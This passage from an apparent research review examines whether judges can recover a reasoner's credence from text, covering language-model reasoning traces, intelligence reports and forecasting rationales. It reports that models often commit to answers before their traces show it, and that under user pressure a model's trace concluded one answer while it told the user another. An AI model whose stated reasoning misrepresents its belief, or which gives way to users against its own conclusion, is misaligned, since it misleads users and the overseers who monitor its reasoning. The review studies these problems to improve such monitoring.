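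The other objection, which matters more for attribution, is that the probe predicts which option the model will choose, and that prediction, like a resampling frequency, can differ from the model's credence in the option. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95%, the probe's choice at that point kept 97% of the model's original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. This is good evidence that the rest of the text seldom improved the answer. Since most of the early choices were right, DeepSeek-R1 may well have been confident in them, but the researchers didn't ask it for a probability at those points. The experiment therefore can't show whether a monitor that reported "80% sure of B" halfway through a trace would have been right about the model's credence.

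The lag was also smaller in smaller models. Averaged over all points in the MMLU traces, the best probe predicted the final answer 88% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it and 55% for one with 1.5 billion parameters. A small model has less of the answer available in advance, so it works out more of it while writing.

### Counting commitments that come before the text

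*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* looked for the same lag in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At the end of each step, the researchers applied the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into word probabilities before the model has finished processing. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's probability was above 0.3, and the text as committed once the correct answer had appeared in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a test of planning routes through a network, to 92%, for a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro.

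Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were what the researchers call confabulated steps, where the text and the reading disagree and the reading barely moves. They interpret these steps as deliberation that continues after the decision. In an experiment that supports this interpretation, replacing the text of such a step with text from another trace lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for a neighbouring step. As in Boppana and colleagues' study, the result depended on the task. Cutting a trace short at one of these steps, rather than at a neighbouring step, raised accuracy by 8 points on logical deduction but made no difference on competition mathematics or GPQA.

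The headline figures are harder to interpret than they look, because both measures track the *correct* answer. A model firmly committed to a wrong answer counts as uncommitted, even though credence in a false answer is what a judge most needs to read correctly. A trace that mentions the correct option only to reject it counts as having reached the correct answer. The logit lens can also register a word the model is about to write instead of a conclusion it has reached. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B derived that an expression could not be smaller than 16, but the reading for "16" was 0.00. The reading rose to 1.00 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

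The 58.0% is also questionable because a reading that stays low while the answer is already in the text would also meet the criterion for a confabulated step. About 85% of these steps came from traces that did not meet the study's test for early commitment, a lead of at least two steps over the text. That is hard to reconcile with long stretches of writing after a decision, unless the string search often missed the written answer. However, a check of 314 traces favours the researchers' interpretation, since the reading stayed above the threshold at every confabulated step and averaged 0.85. The safest conclusion is that models of this size often settle early on some tasks, but this method can't establish how often.

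The 61.9% comes from a string search and a threshold, not from judges. The researchers also asked three language models to classify the mismatches. All three chose the same label in 71% of cases, but the majority label matched the one from the internal readings in only 24%. The researchers take this as evidence that the text hides what the model is doing. However, 82% of the judges' labels were "premature convergence", which also means that the model settled early, so the judges often noticed the same thing but gave it a different name. The judges labelled whole traces, while the detectors labelled single steps. The judges also received a summary of the internal readings along with the text, so the exercise does not measure what a reader can learn from the text alone.

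### Backtracking as a sign of doubt

Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were a little over twice as common in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces where the probe was less confident as in those where it was highly confident throughout. The ratio was nearly the same for GPT-OSS, but such passages were far more common overall, making up 9.6% of the steps in its less confident traces and 5.3% in the others.

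A judge can make some use of these rates. Of the 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, 215 (41%) were highly confident. If a 50-step trace contained no such passage, and each step had the same independent chance of being one, the probability that the trace belongs to the confident group would rise from 0.41 to about 0.72. For a 20-step trace, it would rise only to 0.54. These rough figures also assume that the judge knows the rates for this model on this kind of question. Using DeepSeek-R1's rates for GPT-OSS would make nearly every GPT-OSS trace look doubtful.

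Where these passages occur is much less informative than how many there are. The researchers checked whether the passages tended to come within ten steps of a shift of at least 20 points in the probe's reading. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA the pattern reversed. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA. The results also varied substantially with the length of the window and the size of the shift. When a model writes "wait, let me reconsider", that is therefore weak evidence that it is unsure about the question as a whole, and almost no evidence that its belief has just changed.

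### Finding the steps that change the answer

Du and colleagues set judges the harder task of picking out the steps that made a difference. This is hard because steps with similar wording can have different effects. In their geometry example, the two steps that flagged a possible error read almost alike. The first left the chance of the model's final answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

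The main test used 1,800 responses by Qwen3-1.7B to 180 mathematics problems. Only 1.8% of the steps clearly moved the resampling frequency by more than 0.10. Four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, rated each step from −1 to 1 according to how much it had changed the likely answer. The researchers also trained the same four models further on the resampling data to produce specialised *critics*.

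They scored both with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that matter, averaged as the judge flags more steps. Random guessing scores about 0.02. Scoring estimates from half of the continuations against labels from the other half gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6. The best untrained judge reached 0.065. Training helped a lot, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer.

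| Held-out problems from the same sets | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, area under the curve | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Critics, share of their top 0.5% of steps that mattered | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.61 | 0.72 |

On wrong answers, the critics' most confident choices were nearly as good as the noise allowed. The untrained judges also did better on wrong answers than on right ones, but even then, fewer than one in five of the steps they chose most confidently mattered. Du and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because the decisive step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, and a critic can learn to flag such steps without following the argument. In a correct solution, the decisive step tends to be in the middle and looks like the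 steps around it.

An appendix describes a version closer to credence attribution. The judge estimated the *level*, which is the probability that the model would reach its final answer from a given point, and Du and colleagues subtracted neighbouring estimates to get the change. Judges of every size did no better than chance, scoring 0.018 to 0.027. The critics also learned to predict levels. In both cases, Du and colleagues scored only the changes, so the results do not show how accurate the levels were.

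A judge could estimate levels well and still fail this test, so failing to find changes is little evidence of how well it estimates levels. Suppose that the true levels have a standard deviation of 0.35 and that the judge's estimate at each step has an independent error of 0.15. Its estimates would correlate with the true levels at 0.92. Subtracting two estimates combines their errors, so the typical error in a change would be about 0.21. The median change among the steps that Du and colleagues counted as important was about 0.31. If only 1.8% of steps had a change of that size, the rest had none, and the judge flagged every apparent change of at least 0.31, only about one flagged step in seventeen would be real. These errors are invented, and a real judge's errors at neighbouring steps would probably be similar and partly cancel when subtracted.

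The instructions for this version also had a weakness, because they gave the judge the whole response and the correct answer while it estimated the level at an earlier step. With the ending in view, the judge might have given a high number at every step, which would leave almost no changes to find.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

A judge can read a trace correctly and still wrongly predict the model's answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the reply eight times without new evidence. Some challenges were as mild as "Are you sure?", and others suggested a particular wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B worked through a question about tonsils again, concluded in its trace that the answer was C, and then told the user it was D.

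They looked at questions the model initially answered correctly and found the round in which its answer first became wrong. A judge, also Qwen3-32B, read the trace from that round without seeing the question's text or the correct answer, and named the option the trace supported. The table covers the two main sets of 700 multiple-choice questions, with case counts calculated from the published percentages.

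| Questions and setting | First wrong answers | Trace still supported the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, with thinking | 67 | 34 (51%) |
| General knowledge, without thinking | 179 | 23 (13%) |
| MMLU-Pro, with thinking | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| MMLU-Pro, without thinking | 82 | 12 (15%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning stage creates the gap between trace and answer, but the counts suggest a weaker conclusion. With thinking, cases in which the trace supported the right answer but the final answer was wrong rose from 23 to 34 and from 12 to 20. Cases in which the trace did not support the right answer fell much more, from 156 to 33 and from 70 to 20. Thinking mostly prevented the second kind of failure, so the first kind made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

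Results for other models are only suggestive, because each rests on between 9 and 21 cases. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS resembled Qwen3-32B with thinking, and a Gemma model that reasoned within its ordinary reply resembled Qwen3-32B without thinking. On grade-school arithmetic, where the answer is the last line of the working, the share for Qwen3-32B with thinking was 32% of 25 cases.

A second judge, GPT-4o, mostly agreed with the first. It read 100 traces that the first judge had found to support the right answer, even though the model gave a wrong one. GPT-4o named the same option as the first judge in 86 cases, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in 1. Both judges saw the traces cut to 6,000 characters, so if the cut removed the end of a long trace, both would have missed any change of conclusion there.

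A second check suggests that this is not the usual explanation. The researchers read the model's probabilities for the letter that would come right after the trace. In 84% of 80 such cases, the right letter was the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. This is in effect a forced answer, and it agrees with the trace, unlike the reply the model actually wrote.

This result is favourable for attribution. The trace and the forced answer both indicate that the model believed C about the tonsils, and only the public reply indicates D. A judge that attributed a high credence in C would probably be right, but a score based on the final answer would count it as wrong. Asking the model for a probability straight after the trace would help to establish what it believed, though it might give way to the user there too. Some traces were not firm, however. When the researchers had the model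 rewrite its answer to match its trace, the rewriting did harm in 56% of the general-knowledge cases where it was applied and corrected only 13%. They explain that a trace written under pressure contains the user's suggestion as well as the right answer.

Du and colleagues found that under pressure a trace can also express doubt after the answer has become fixed, whereas in Li and colleagues' cases the answer changed while the text stayed firm. Du's team gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and asked it for a verdict. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that changed the likely answer. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, this fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. In one of these traces, the model discussed the case at length and repeatedly questioned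 the writer's conduct, although its verdict had been close to certain from the first step.

### Why the results differ

A hypothetical trace can illustrate most of these findings. Suppose a model gives the bridge a 0.80 chance of reopening before it writes anything, and would answer "yes" in 97% of continuations from any point. It writes that the question is a coin toss until near the end, where it mentions the load test and concludes "four chances in five". A competent judge that reads the whole trace correctly attributes 0.80 to the model. The same judge replies "N/A" if it reads only the first half and has to predict the answer, although a probe already predicts "yes". If asked for the decisive step, it wrongly picks the load test, which changed neither the model's probability nor its answer.

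| Study | What the judge had to work out | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Read Your Own Mind* | How the probability is spread over possible answers | Stated confidence | Rank correlation of 0.57 on long traces |
| Boppana and colleagues | The coming answer, from part of the trace | The final answer | Late on easy questions, level with the probes on R1's hard ones |
| Du and colleagues | Which steps changed the likely answer | Resampling frequencies | Far below the ceiling, worst when the answer was right |
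| *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* | The type of mismatch | Internal readings | 24% agreement |
| Li and colleagues | The answer that the trace supports | A second judge | 86% agreement |

Judges' accuracy probably depended most on what they were asked. They did best when asked what a trace concludes, less well when asked how confident the model was, and worst when asked to find when something changed. None of the poor results comes from a test that asked judges to estimate the model's credence and compared their estimates with its actual credence.

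On easy questions, a model often settles on an answer before it starts writing, so its early text misrepresents how confident it is. A judge could still score well on these questions by always answering 0.95, because the model's final credence is usually high. On hard questions, the text follows the model's progress more closely, and credences vary enough for a judge to show some skill. The 270 questions in *Read Your Own Mind* mixed trivia with competition mathematics, which makes it easier to tell confident traces from doubtful ones than it would be within a set of similar questions.

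Model size matters for a related reason. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 could settle on an answer to many MMLU questions immediately, while its smaller relatives had to work towards their answers in writing. The most favourable study used one of these smaller models as its reasoner, so the study's good result may not carry over to a much stronger model answering the same questions.

Longer traces helped the judge that read whole traces, which had more evidence to combine and needed to give only one number, but they made decisive steps harder to find. When Du and colleagues switched on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode, which produces hundreds of steps, the share of steps that mattered fell to about 0.5%. The trained critics scored 0.037 to 0.066, against a ceiling that had also dropped, to about 0.3. A model that reasons freely may also write as much as DeepSeek did in *Read Your Own Mind*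 but include less information about how sure it is.

The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Among Du and colleagues' untrained judges, the best model scored three times as high as the smallest, so a stronger judge might do considerably better. Their trained critics hardly improved with size, however, which suggests that for some questions the text itself limits how well any judge can do.

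A single experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would collect one set of traces from a small and a large reasoner on easy and hard questions, then ask the same strong judge to predict the coming answer and the reasoner's credence at several points in each trace. At each point, the researcher would also ask the reasoner for its probability in a separate copy of the conversation, and a judge without the trace would supply a baseline. If the judge with the trace beat that baseline on credence at the end of the trace but not in the middle, the early text would be the source of the difficulty. If it did not beat the baseline at the end either, the encouraging correlation of 0.57 would probably be due more to the mix of questions and the instructions to discuss confidence than to anything in ordinary reasoning.

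## How well readers recover the probabilities of human forecasters and analysts

Most published forecasts of political events contain no probabilities. In 2006, the private intelligence company Stratfor wrote that an ayatollah had "a fair chance" of joining Iran's Assembly of Experts, which could mean 20%, 50% or 80%. Researchers who want to score such forecasts have readers infer a number. In studies of intelligence reports, readers estimate the probabilities, but there is usually no record of the writers' own probabilities to compare them with. Forecasting tournaments do keep that record, but in the main studies of the forecasters' written rationales, readers and programs infer something other than the probabilities.

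### Inferring probabilities from intelligence reports

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) introduces a method for scoring forecasts made in words. The researchers extract each predicted event from a report, keeping the original wording. Several readers study the report and estimate how probable it implies each event is, setting aside their own beliefs, and the researchers average the estimates. Other people, who have not seen the report, decide whether each event happened. The researchers then score the averages as if they were probabilities stated in the report.

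Three readers with long experience of intelligence or national policy read 14 documents by Stratfor, the defence publisher Jane's and the US intelligence community, and estimated the probabilities of 237 events mentioned in them. One document noted that Arab groups in Kirkuk "continue to resist violently" what they saw as Kurdish encroachment. From this, the readers put the probability of further violent resistance at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. Another passage described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and their estimates were 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. Turkey could be determined without being likely to succeed, so the readers had to guess how likely the authors thought success was.

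The three readers' ratings had an *intraclass correlation* of 0.70 across the 201 events they all rated. This measure equals 1 when readers give identical numbers. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one reader's numbers are consistently higher than another's, as happened here, where one reader averaged 0.71 and another 0.62. For the six people who read the two US intelligence estimates, the intraclass correlation was slightly lower, at 0.62.

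Averaging several readers makes the result more stable. If single readers agree at $\rho$, the averages of two separate panels of $k$ readers should agree at about

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

which gives 0.88 for three readers and $\rho = 0.70$. But as with panels of language models, averaging does not remove a misreading that all the readers share.

Disagreement between readers also affects how accurate a report appears. If Turkey had eliminated the safe haven, the report's error would have been 0.30 using one reader's probability and 0.70 using another's. Over the 187 events with a clear outcome, the averaged probabilities had a mean absolute error of 0.36, which looks poor because always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.50. Lehner and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of events than to the readers or authors. Authors tend to write about events they consider likely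 but not obvious, and 114 of the 187 averages fell between 0.7 and 0.9. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.75 has an expected absolute error of $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.375$.

Calibration is less sensitive to this problem. The researchers group the forecasts by probability and calculate

$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k\,(f_k - o_k)^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the probability in group $k$, $o_k$ is the share of its events that happened, $N_k$ is the number of forecasts in the group and $N$ is the total. This *calibration index* is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The inferred probabilities scored 0.018, slightly better than the 0.025 that Philip Tetlock had found for political experts who gave their own numbers.

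Most of the readers were working years after the events and may have remembered what happened, which would have made the reports look more accurate than they were. To check this, Lehner and colleagues had them read three Stratfor documents at the start of the forecast period. Calibration was about the same as for the older Stratfor documents, and the inferred probabilities were better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Hindsight would have favored the older documents, although the two sets also covered different years.

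The inferred probabilities therefore behave like reasonable forecasts. But nobody recorded the authors' own probabilities, so it is unknown whether the inferred ones match what the authors believed.

### Readers who disagree by half the scale

Readers agreed much less in a later study. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and recruited five experienced analysts as readers. Each reader gave their own probability for an event, read the report, and then gave the probability that the report implied. At least two readers answered 83 of the questions. On 22 of these, their inferred probabilities differed by 0.5 or more.

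The questions may be part of the problem. Stastny and Lehner give a fictional passage in the style of the reports. It states with "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence. The matching question asks whether two groups will clash before a given date, with at least 100 deaths in one week. A report's authors may never have considered such a precise claim, so two readers could agree about how worried the authors were and still give different probabilities for such a clash.

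The inferred probabilities were also badly calibrated, with an index of 0.097. Only a third of the events that readers put at around 0.70 happened. The authors may have been overconfident, the readers may have read too much into the reports, or the questions may have described rarer events than the authors had in mind. Without the authors' own probability estimates, we can't tell these explanations apart.

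A reader's own view explains very roughly an eighth of the variation in the probabilities they inferred. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argues that the readers largely reported their own views. Their own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they inferred, but two forecasts of the same event tend to correlate even if the reader sets their own view aside completely. A better baseline is the correlation between one reader's inferences and another reader's own forecasts, which averaged 0.26 in these data, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. The estimate of an eighth is the difference between the squares of these two correlations, about 0.12.

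Mandel also found that a report's measured accuracy depended on who read it. The readers' average *Brier scores* (mean squared distance between forecast and outcome) ranged from 0.145 for the best reader to 0.362 for the worst. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. However, each reader answered a different set of questions, and an easy set would improve the scores for both their own forecasts and the ones they inferred.

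Readers could tell a report's view from their own when the two conflicted. One reader started at 60%, inferred 75% from the report, and then lowered their own estimate to 25%. In 37 of 190 revisions, readers moved away from the probability they had inferred, and 32 of those moves brought them closer to the truth. These readers apparently learned from the report's analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

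Stastny and Lehner measure what a report conveys to readers and do not claim to recover what its authors believed, which may differ. They treat the average of readers' answers, when those answers cluster tightly, as a fair reflection of the report "irrespective of what the authors may or may not have intended". That makes sense for judging how well a report informs its customers, who have only the text. It also avoids having to decide whose credence a report expresses when analysts from several agencies have agreed on the wording.

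### Analysts who recorded their own numbers

Canada's strategic intelligence unit put a number from 0 to 10 beside most unconditional forecasts in internal versions of its reports, a kind of record that these studies lacked. For example, "very unlikely" might appear with 1/10 next to it. The unit left the numbers out of the finished reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts over about six years.

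| Study | Who supplied the probabilities | Calibration index | Typical gap (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehner and colleagues | Readers of 14 documents | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| Stastny and Lehner | Readers of 41 reports | 0.097 | 0.31 |
| Mandel and Barnes | The analysts | 0.016 | 0.13 |

Lehner and colleagues' readers inferred probabilities that were about as well calibrated as those the Canadian analysts wrote down, but the probabilities Stastny and Lehner's readers inferred were far less well calibrated. The three studies used different reports and events, so the table cannot show how much accuracy is lost when someone has to infer the probability.

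The Canadian analysts were also underconfident, because events that they thought likely happened even more often than they expected. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by replacing each forecast $f$ with

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a},$$

and found that $a = 2.2$ gave the best calibration. This moves a forecast of 0.75 to 0.92. A judge who made the same correction would have a better forecast of the event but a worse attribution, because the analyst's recorded probability was 0.75. Research that scores inferred probabilities only against outcomes would reward the judge for this mistake.

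*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, a later study of the Canadian programme, found that accuracy fell substantially when recipients of the reports interpreted the probability words for themselves. Assigning each word a fixed number seems to work better. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence.

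Readers also can't recover the detail that is lost when a writer puts a probability into words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded numbers from a set of 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal categories, and accuracy consistently fell. If a writer uses "likely" for everything from 0.55 to 0.80, and all values in that range are equally common, a reader who knows this and always answers with the midpoint will still misjudge the writer's probability by about 0.06 on average.

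Researchers could use the Canadian archive to test attribution directly by having readers infer probabilities from the finished reports and comparing them with the internal numbers. However, managers reviewed the forecasts and colleagues often contributed, so a number may not be one person's credence. The numbers also seem to have followed the wording closely. About 16% of unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words too vague to translate, such as "could" or "might". A reader with the right codebook could therefore do well by looking up each phrase without following the argument.

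### Forecasts with a number and a rationale

In a forecasting tournament, people give a probability for each question and can add a written rationale. The organisers usually score the probabilities with the Brier score, which gives forecasters a reason to be frank. If someone with credence $p$ submits the forecast $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. A contest for first place weakens this incentive, because an exaggerated forecast may offer a better chance of beating everyone else. Even so, a tournament forecast is a much better reference credence than anything available for most intelligence reports.

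Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. One forecaster, for example, gave Kim Jong Un a 5% chance of visiting Seoul before October 2019 and explained that no North Korean leader had been there since the partition of Korea. The researchers ranked forecasters by accuracy and trained programs to tell the best from the worst using only their writing. They did not try to recover the forecasters' probabilities, such as the 5%. With the top and bottom 500 forecasters, the programs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

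The better forecasters wrote longer rationales, used more numbers and referred more often to the past. They also made more statements that a program classed as uncertain. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were associated with better forecasting, and "it will be" with worse. A careful forecaster may well write "it seems unlikely" about an event they give a 5% chance, so a reader who took the phrase as a sign of indecision would greatly overestimate the forecaster's credence.

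Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, used a neural network to predict question outcomes from stated probabilities and 96,664 justifications posted on the same site. Adding the justifications raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.2% when the network used only the forecasts submitted on a given day, and from 78.8% to 80.8% when it also used forecasts from the previous ten days. The justifications helped the network weight the stated probabilities, which is a different task from inferring a probability that isn't given.

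These justifications may also give a reader little information, since their median length was 23 tokens and a quarter had ten or fewer. One that short might mention a single fact and leave out how strongly the writer weighed it.

The most recent of these studies, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers 55,463 forecasts with rationales from ACE, a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, such as using statistics, relying on gut feeling or oversimplifying. A regression combined the scores into one measure of quality. This measure correlated at 0.19 with how accurate a forecast was relative to other recent forecasts on the same question. Averaged over a season for each forecaster, it correlated at 0.51 with the forecaster's accuracy.

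GPT-4o was given the forecast along with the rationale, so these results cannot show whether it could have recovered the number. One of the most useful patterns was whether the forecast and the rationale agreed, and GPT-4o found at least some agreement in nearly every case. This doesn't establish that rationales reveal their writers' probabilities, because it is much easier to see that a text fits a given number than to infer the number. For example, one forecaster gave talks with North Korea a 2% chance of resuming before 2014, explaining that time was running out and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. The same explanation would fit 10% just as well.

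### Skill, quality and credence

These studies make it easy to confuse three tasks, because all of them take a rationale as input and produce a score.

| Task | Question about the writer of a bridge forecast | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judging skill | Is this person usually more accurate than others? | Their record on many questions |
| Judging quality | Is this a well-reasoned rationale? | A scoring guide, or accuracy across many rationales |
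| Recovering the credence | What probability did this person give to the bridge reopening? | The forecast they submitted |

A program could be excellent at judging forecasters' skill but unable to recover their credences, or the reverse. Two people with equally sensible rationales can reach quite different probabilities, so recognizing that a forecaster is skilled doesn't show whether their credence is 0.05 or 0.95.

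Human raters in the ACE tournament came close to doing the third task. In the final season, forecasters read other people's rationales without seeing the probabilities, as a test of attribution requires, but the organisers asked them to rate how *useful* each rationale was from 1 to 5. Average ratings of 5,190 rationales correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for Karvetski and colleagues' measure. In a later study of 42,809 rationales, human ratings of helpfulness did slightly better than the automated measure, at 0.19 against 0.16. Neither set of ratings measures how well the raters could have inferred the missing probabilities.

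### What readers take from style

Raters tended to score longer rationales higher. In the ACE data, ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. The correlation was 0.53 in the later study. People who read language models' explanations also put more trust in longer ones. If readers make the same mistake when they attribute credences, they will assume that someone who writes at length is more certain than someone who writes one sentence.

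Confident wording can also make readers trust a forecaster more, because people tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone studied this tendency, called the *confidence heuristic*, in 2004. How much readers trust a forecaster is separate from how sure they think the forecaster is.

The ACE raters did not clearly follow the heuristic. When Karvetski and colleagues considered all the patterns together, the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast was a statement that an event "will" or "will not" happen. People following the heuristic would have rewarded such statements, but the raters gave them almost no weight. The raters were forecasters working from a guide to good reasoning, so they may have been less easily impressed than most readers.

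Assertive wording suggests that a writer's credence is close to 0 or 1, but the reader has to work out which from the argument. Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.02 may sound as sure as someone at 0.98, so a reader who takes a confident tone to mean a high probability will be badly wrong about the first person.

### A test with the number hidden

Forecasting tournament data already pair written arguments with the writers' own probabilities, as a proper test of attribution requires. A researcher could set up such a test as follows.

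1. Select rationales that people submitted together with a forecast, and keep only each person's first one on a question. Later rationales often contain no argument. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times in the ACE data.
2. Delete the writer's forecast and any sentence that repeats it or compares it with other people's forecasts. Keep figures that serve as evidence, such as past success rates, but prepare a second version that replaces them with words.
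3. If the reader will learn from examples, use different forecasters for the examples and for the test. Otherwise, the reader could do well by remembering that one person nearly always says 0.95. The questions should be different too, because forecasts on the same question tend to be similar.
4. Choose questions whose outcomes the reader cannot know. Someone who knows that the bridge reopened may infer too high a probability from every rationale about it.
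5. Ask the reader what probability the writer gave, and ask separately for the reader's own.
6. Give a comparable reader only the question and the date, and ask for the same estimate of the writer's probability.
7. Score both readers against the hidden forecasts.

Deleting the numbers takes care. Asked whether Italy would have a new prime minister by September 2021, one forecaster submitted 100% and mentioned that the crowd's forecast was 98%. A program that removed only the forecaster's own number would leave the crowd's, which is just two points away. A program that removed every digit would also delete dates and numerical evidence, so a person should check at least a sample of the edited texts.

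The gain from the rationale is how much it lowers the mean absolute error. A positive gain does not prove that the reader understood how sure each writer was. For example, if nearly every rationale about Italy treated a new prime minister as almost certain, a reader could score well by giving every writer the same high probability. The researcher should therefore also check whether the reader can correctly rank the probabilities of forecasters who answered the same question at about the same time. Another useful baseline is the median of other people's latest forecasts, which could serve as a guess at the next person's forecast. Karvetski and colleagues use the median of the previous eleven forecasts to measure how difficult a question is.

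The same data could show whether style misleads readers. The researcher would compare each attribution's distance from 0.5 with that of the hidden forecast. If attributions are too extreme for long rationales but not for short ones that express the same credence, readers are giving length too much weight.

For an invented example, suppose a forecaster considers whether at least one lane of the bridge will open before 1 June and writes:

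> Eight of this contractor's last ten bridges opened on time, and the deck is already finished. The load test could still go wrong. I'm at 78%, a bit above the crowd.

The researcher deletes the last sentence and hides the 0.78. In a second version, the researcher replaces "eight of this contractor's last ten bridges" with "most of this contractor's recent bridges". Three comparable readers might then respond as follows.

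| What the reader sees | Attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the date | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| The rationale without the forecast | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| The rationale with the success rate put into words | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The rationale reduces the error by 0.20, but only by 0.12 when the success rate is written in words instead of numbers. The other 0.08 came from a figure that happened to be close to the writer's credence, and the reader may have just copied it. If the contractor had succeeded on only five of ten bridges, and the forecaster had still reached 0.78 because of the finished deck, copying the success rate would have given 0.50. A good set of test rationales should include many such cases, where the writer's conclusion differs from the most prominent number in the text.

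## Tracking changes of belief through a trace

A judge can record how a reasoner's belief changed by attributing a credence at several points in a trace. Researchers use such records to test whether the reasoner changed its mind rationally. The test depends on small differences between attributions, so errors that hardly matter in a single attribution can decide the outcome. Two studies of this kind reached opposite conclusions. Akke and colleagues found that models overreact to new data, while He and colleagues found that models entrench, moving further towards what they already believed.

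### The martingale property

By the martingale property, a rational reasoner's expected future credence equals its present one. Suppose the bridge reasoner is at 0.80 and is waiting for the load test. The bridge will pass with probability 0.8 if it is going to reopen by June and 0.2 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise the reasoner's credence to 0.94 and a failure would lower it to 0.50. The reasoner expects a pass with probability $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$, so its expected credence after the test is

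$$0.68\times 0.94 + 0.32\times 0.50 \approx 0.80.$$

A reasoner may be able to predict whether its next change in belief will be large or small, but not whether it will be up or down on average.

The property is harder to apply to thinking than to load tests. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows, so thinking without new evidence would never change its credence. Real reasoners discover arguments as they think, but a reasoner that can predict which way those arguments will change its credence should already have changed it in that direction.

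The expectation has to be the reasoner's own. The judge in the bridge example, whose own credence is 0.63, puts the probability of a pass at 0.58, so it expects the reasoner's credence to fall from 0.80 to about 0.76, even though it thinks the reasoner will respond to the test perfectly. Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people understand this. Participants who shared another person's starting belief expected new information to leave that person's belief unchanged on average. Those who disagreed expected it to move that person's belief closer to their own, as the theory predicts, but they adjusted too little for how accurate the information was.

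A regression on real data has a similar complication, because it measures what happened on average in the world, not what the reasoner expected. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that if someone starts with a wrong belief, it will drift in a predictable direction even if they update it correctly. Suppose a reasoner gives a credence of 0.90 to claims that are true 70% of the time and 0.10 to claims that are true 30% of the time. When it learns the answers, its credence falls by 0.20 on average in the first group and rises by 0.20 on average in the second. This looks like overreaction, even though the reasoner's only mistake was starting out overconfident.

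### The Martingale Score

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) used a related form of the property to study how models learn from examples in a prompt. If a model learns as a Bayesian would, its forecast for the next example should match its average forecast for any later one. He and colleagues cite that study as evidence against the Bayesian view, and they extend the approach to written reasoning. They regress each change in belief on the belief before it:

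$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{prior}} + e.$$

The slope $M$, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for a rational reasoner. If $M$ is 0.10, two beliefs that start 0.20 apart will end up 0.02 further apart on average. If $M$ is negative, the gap narrows.

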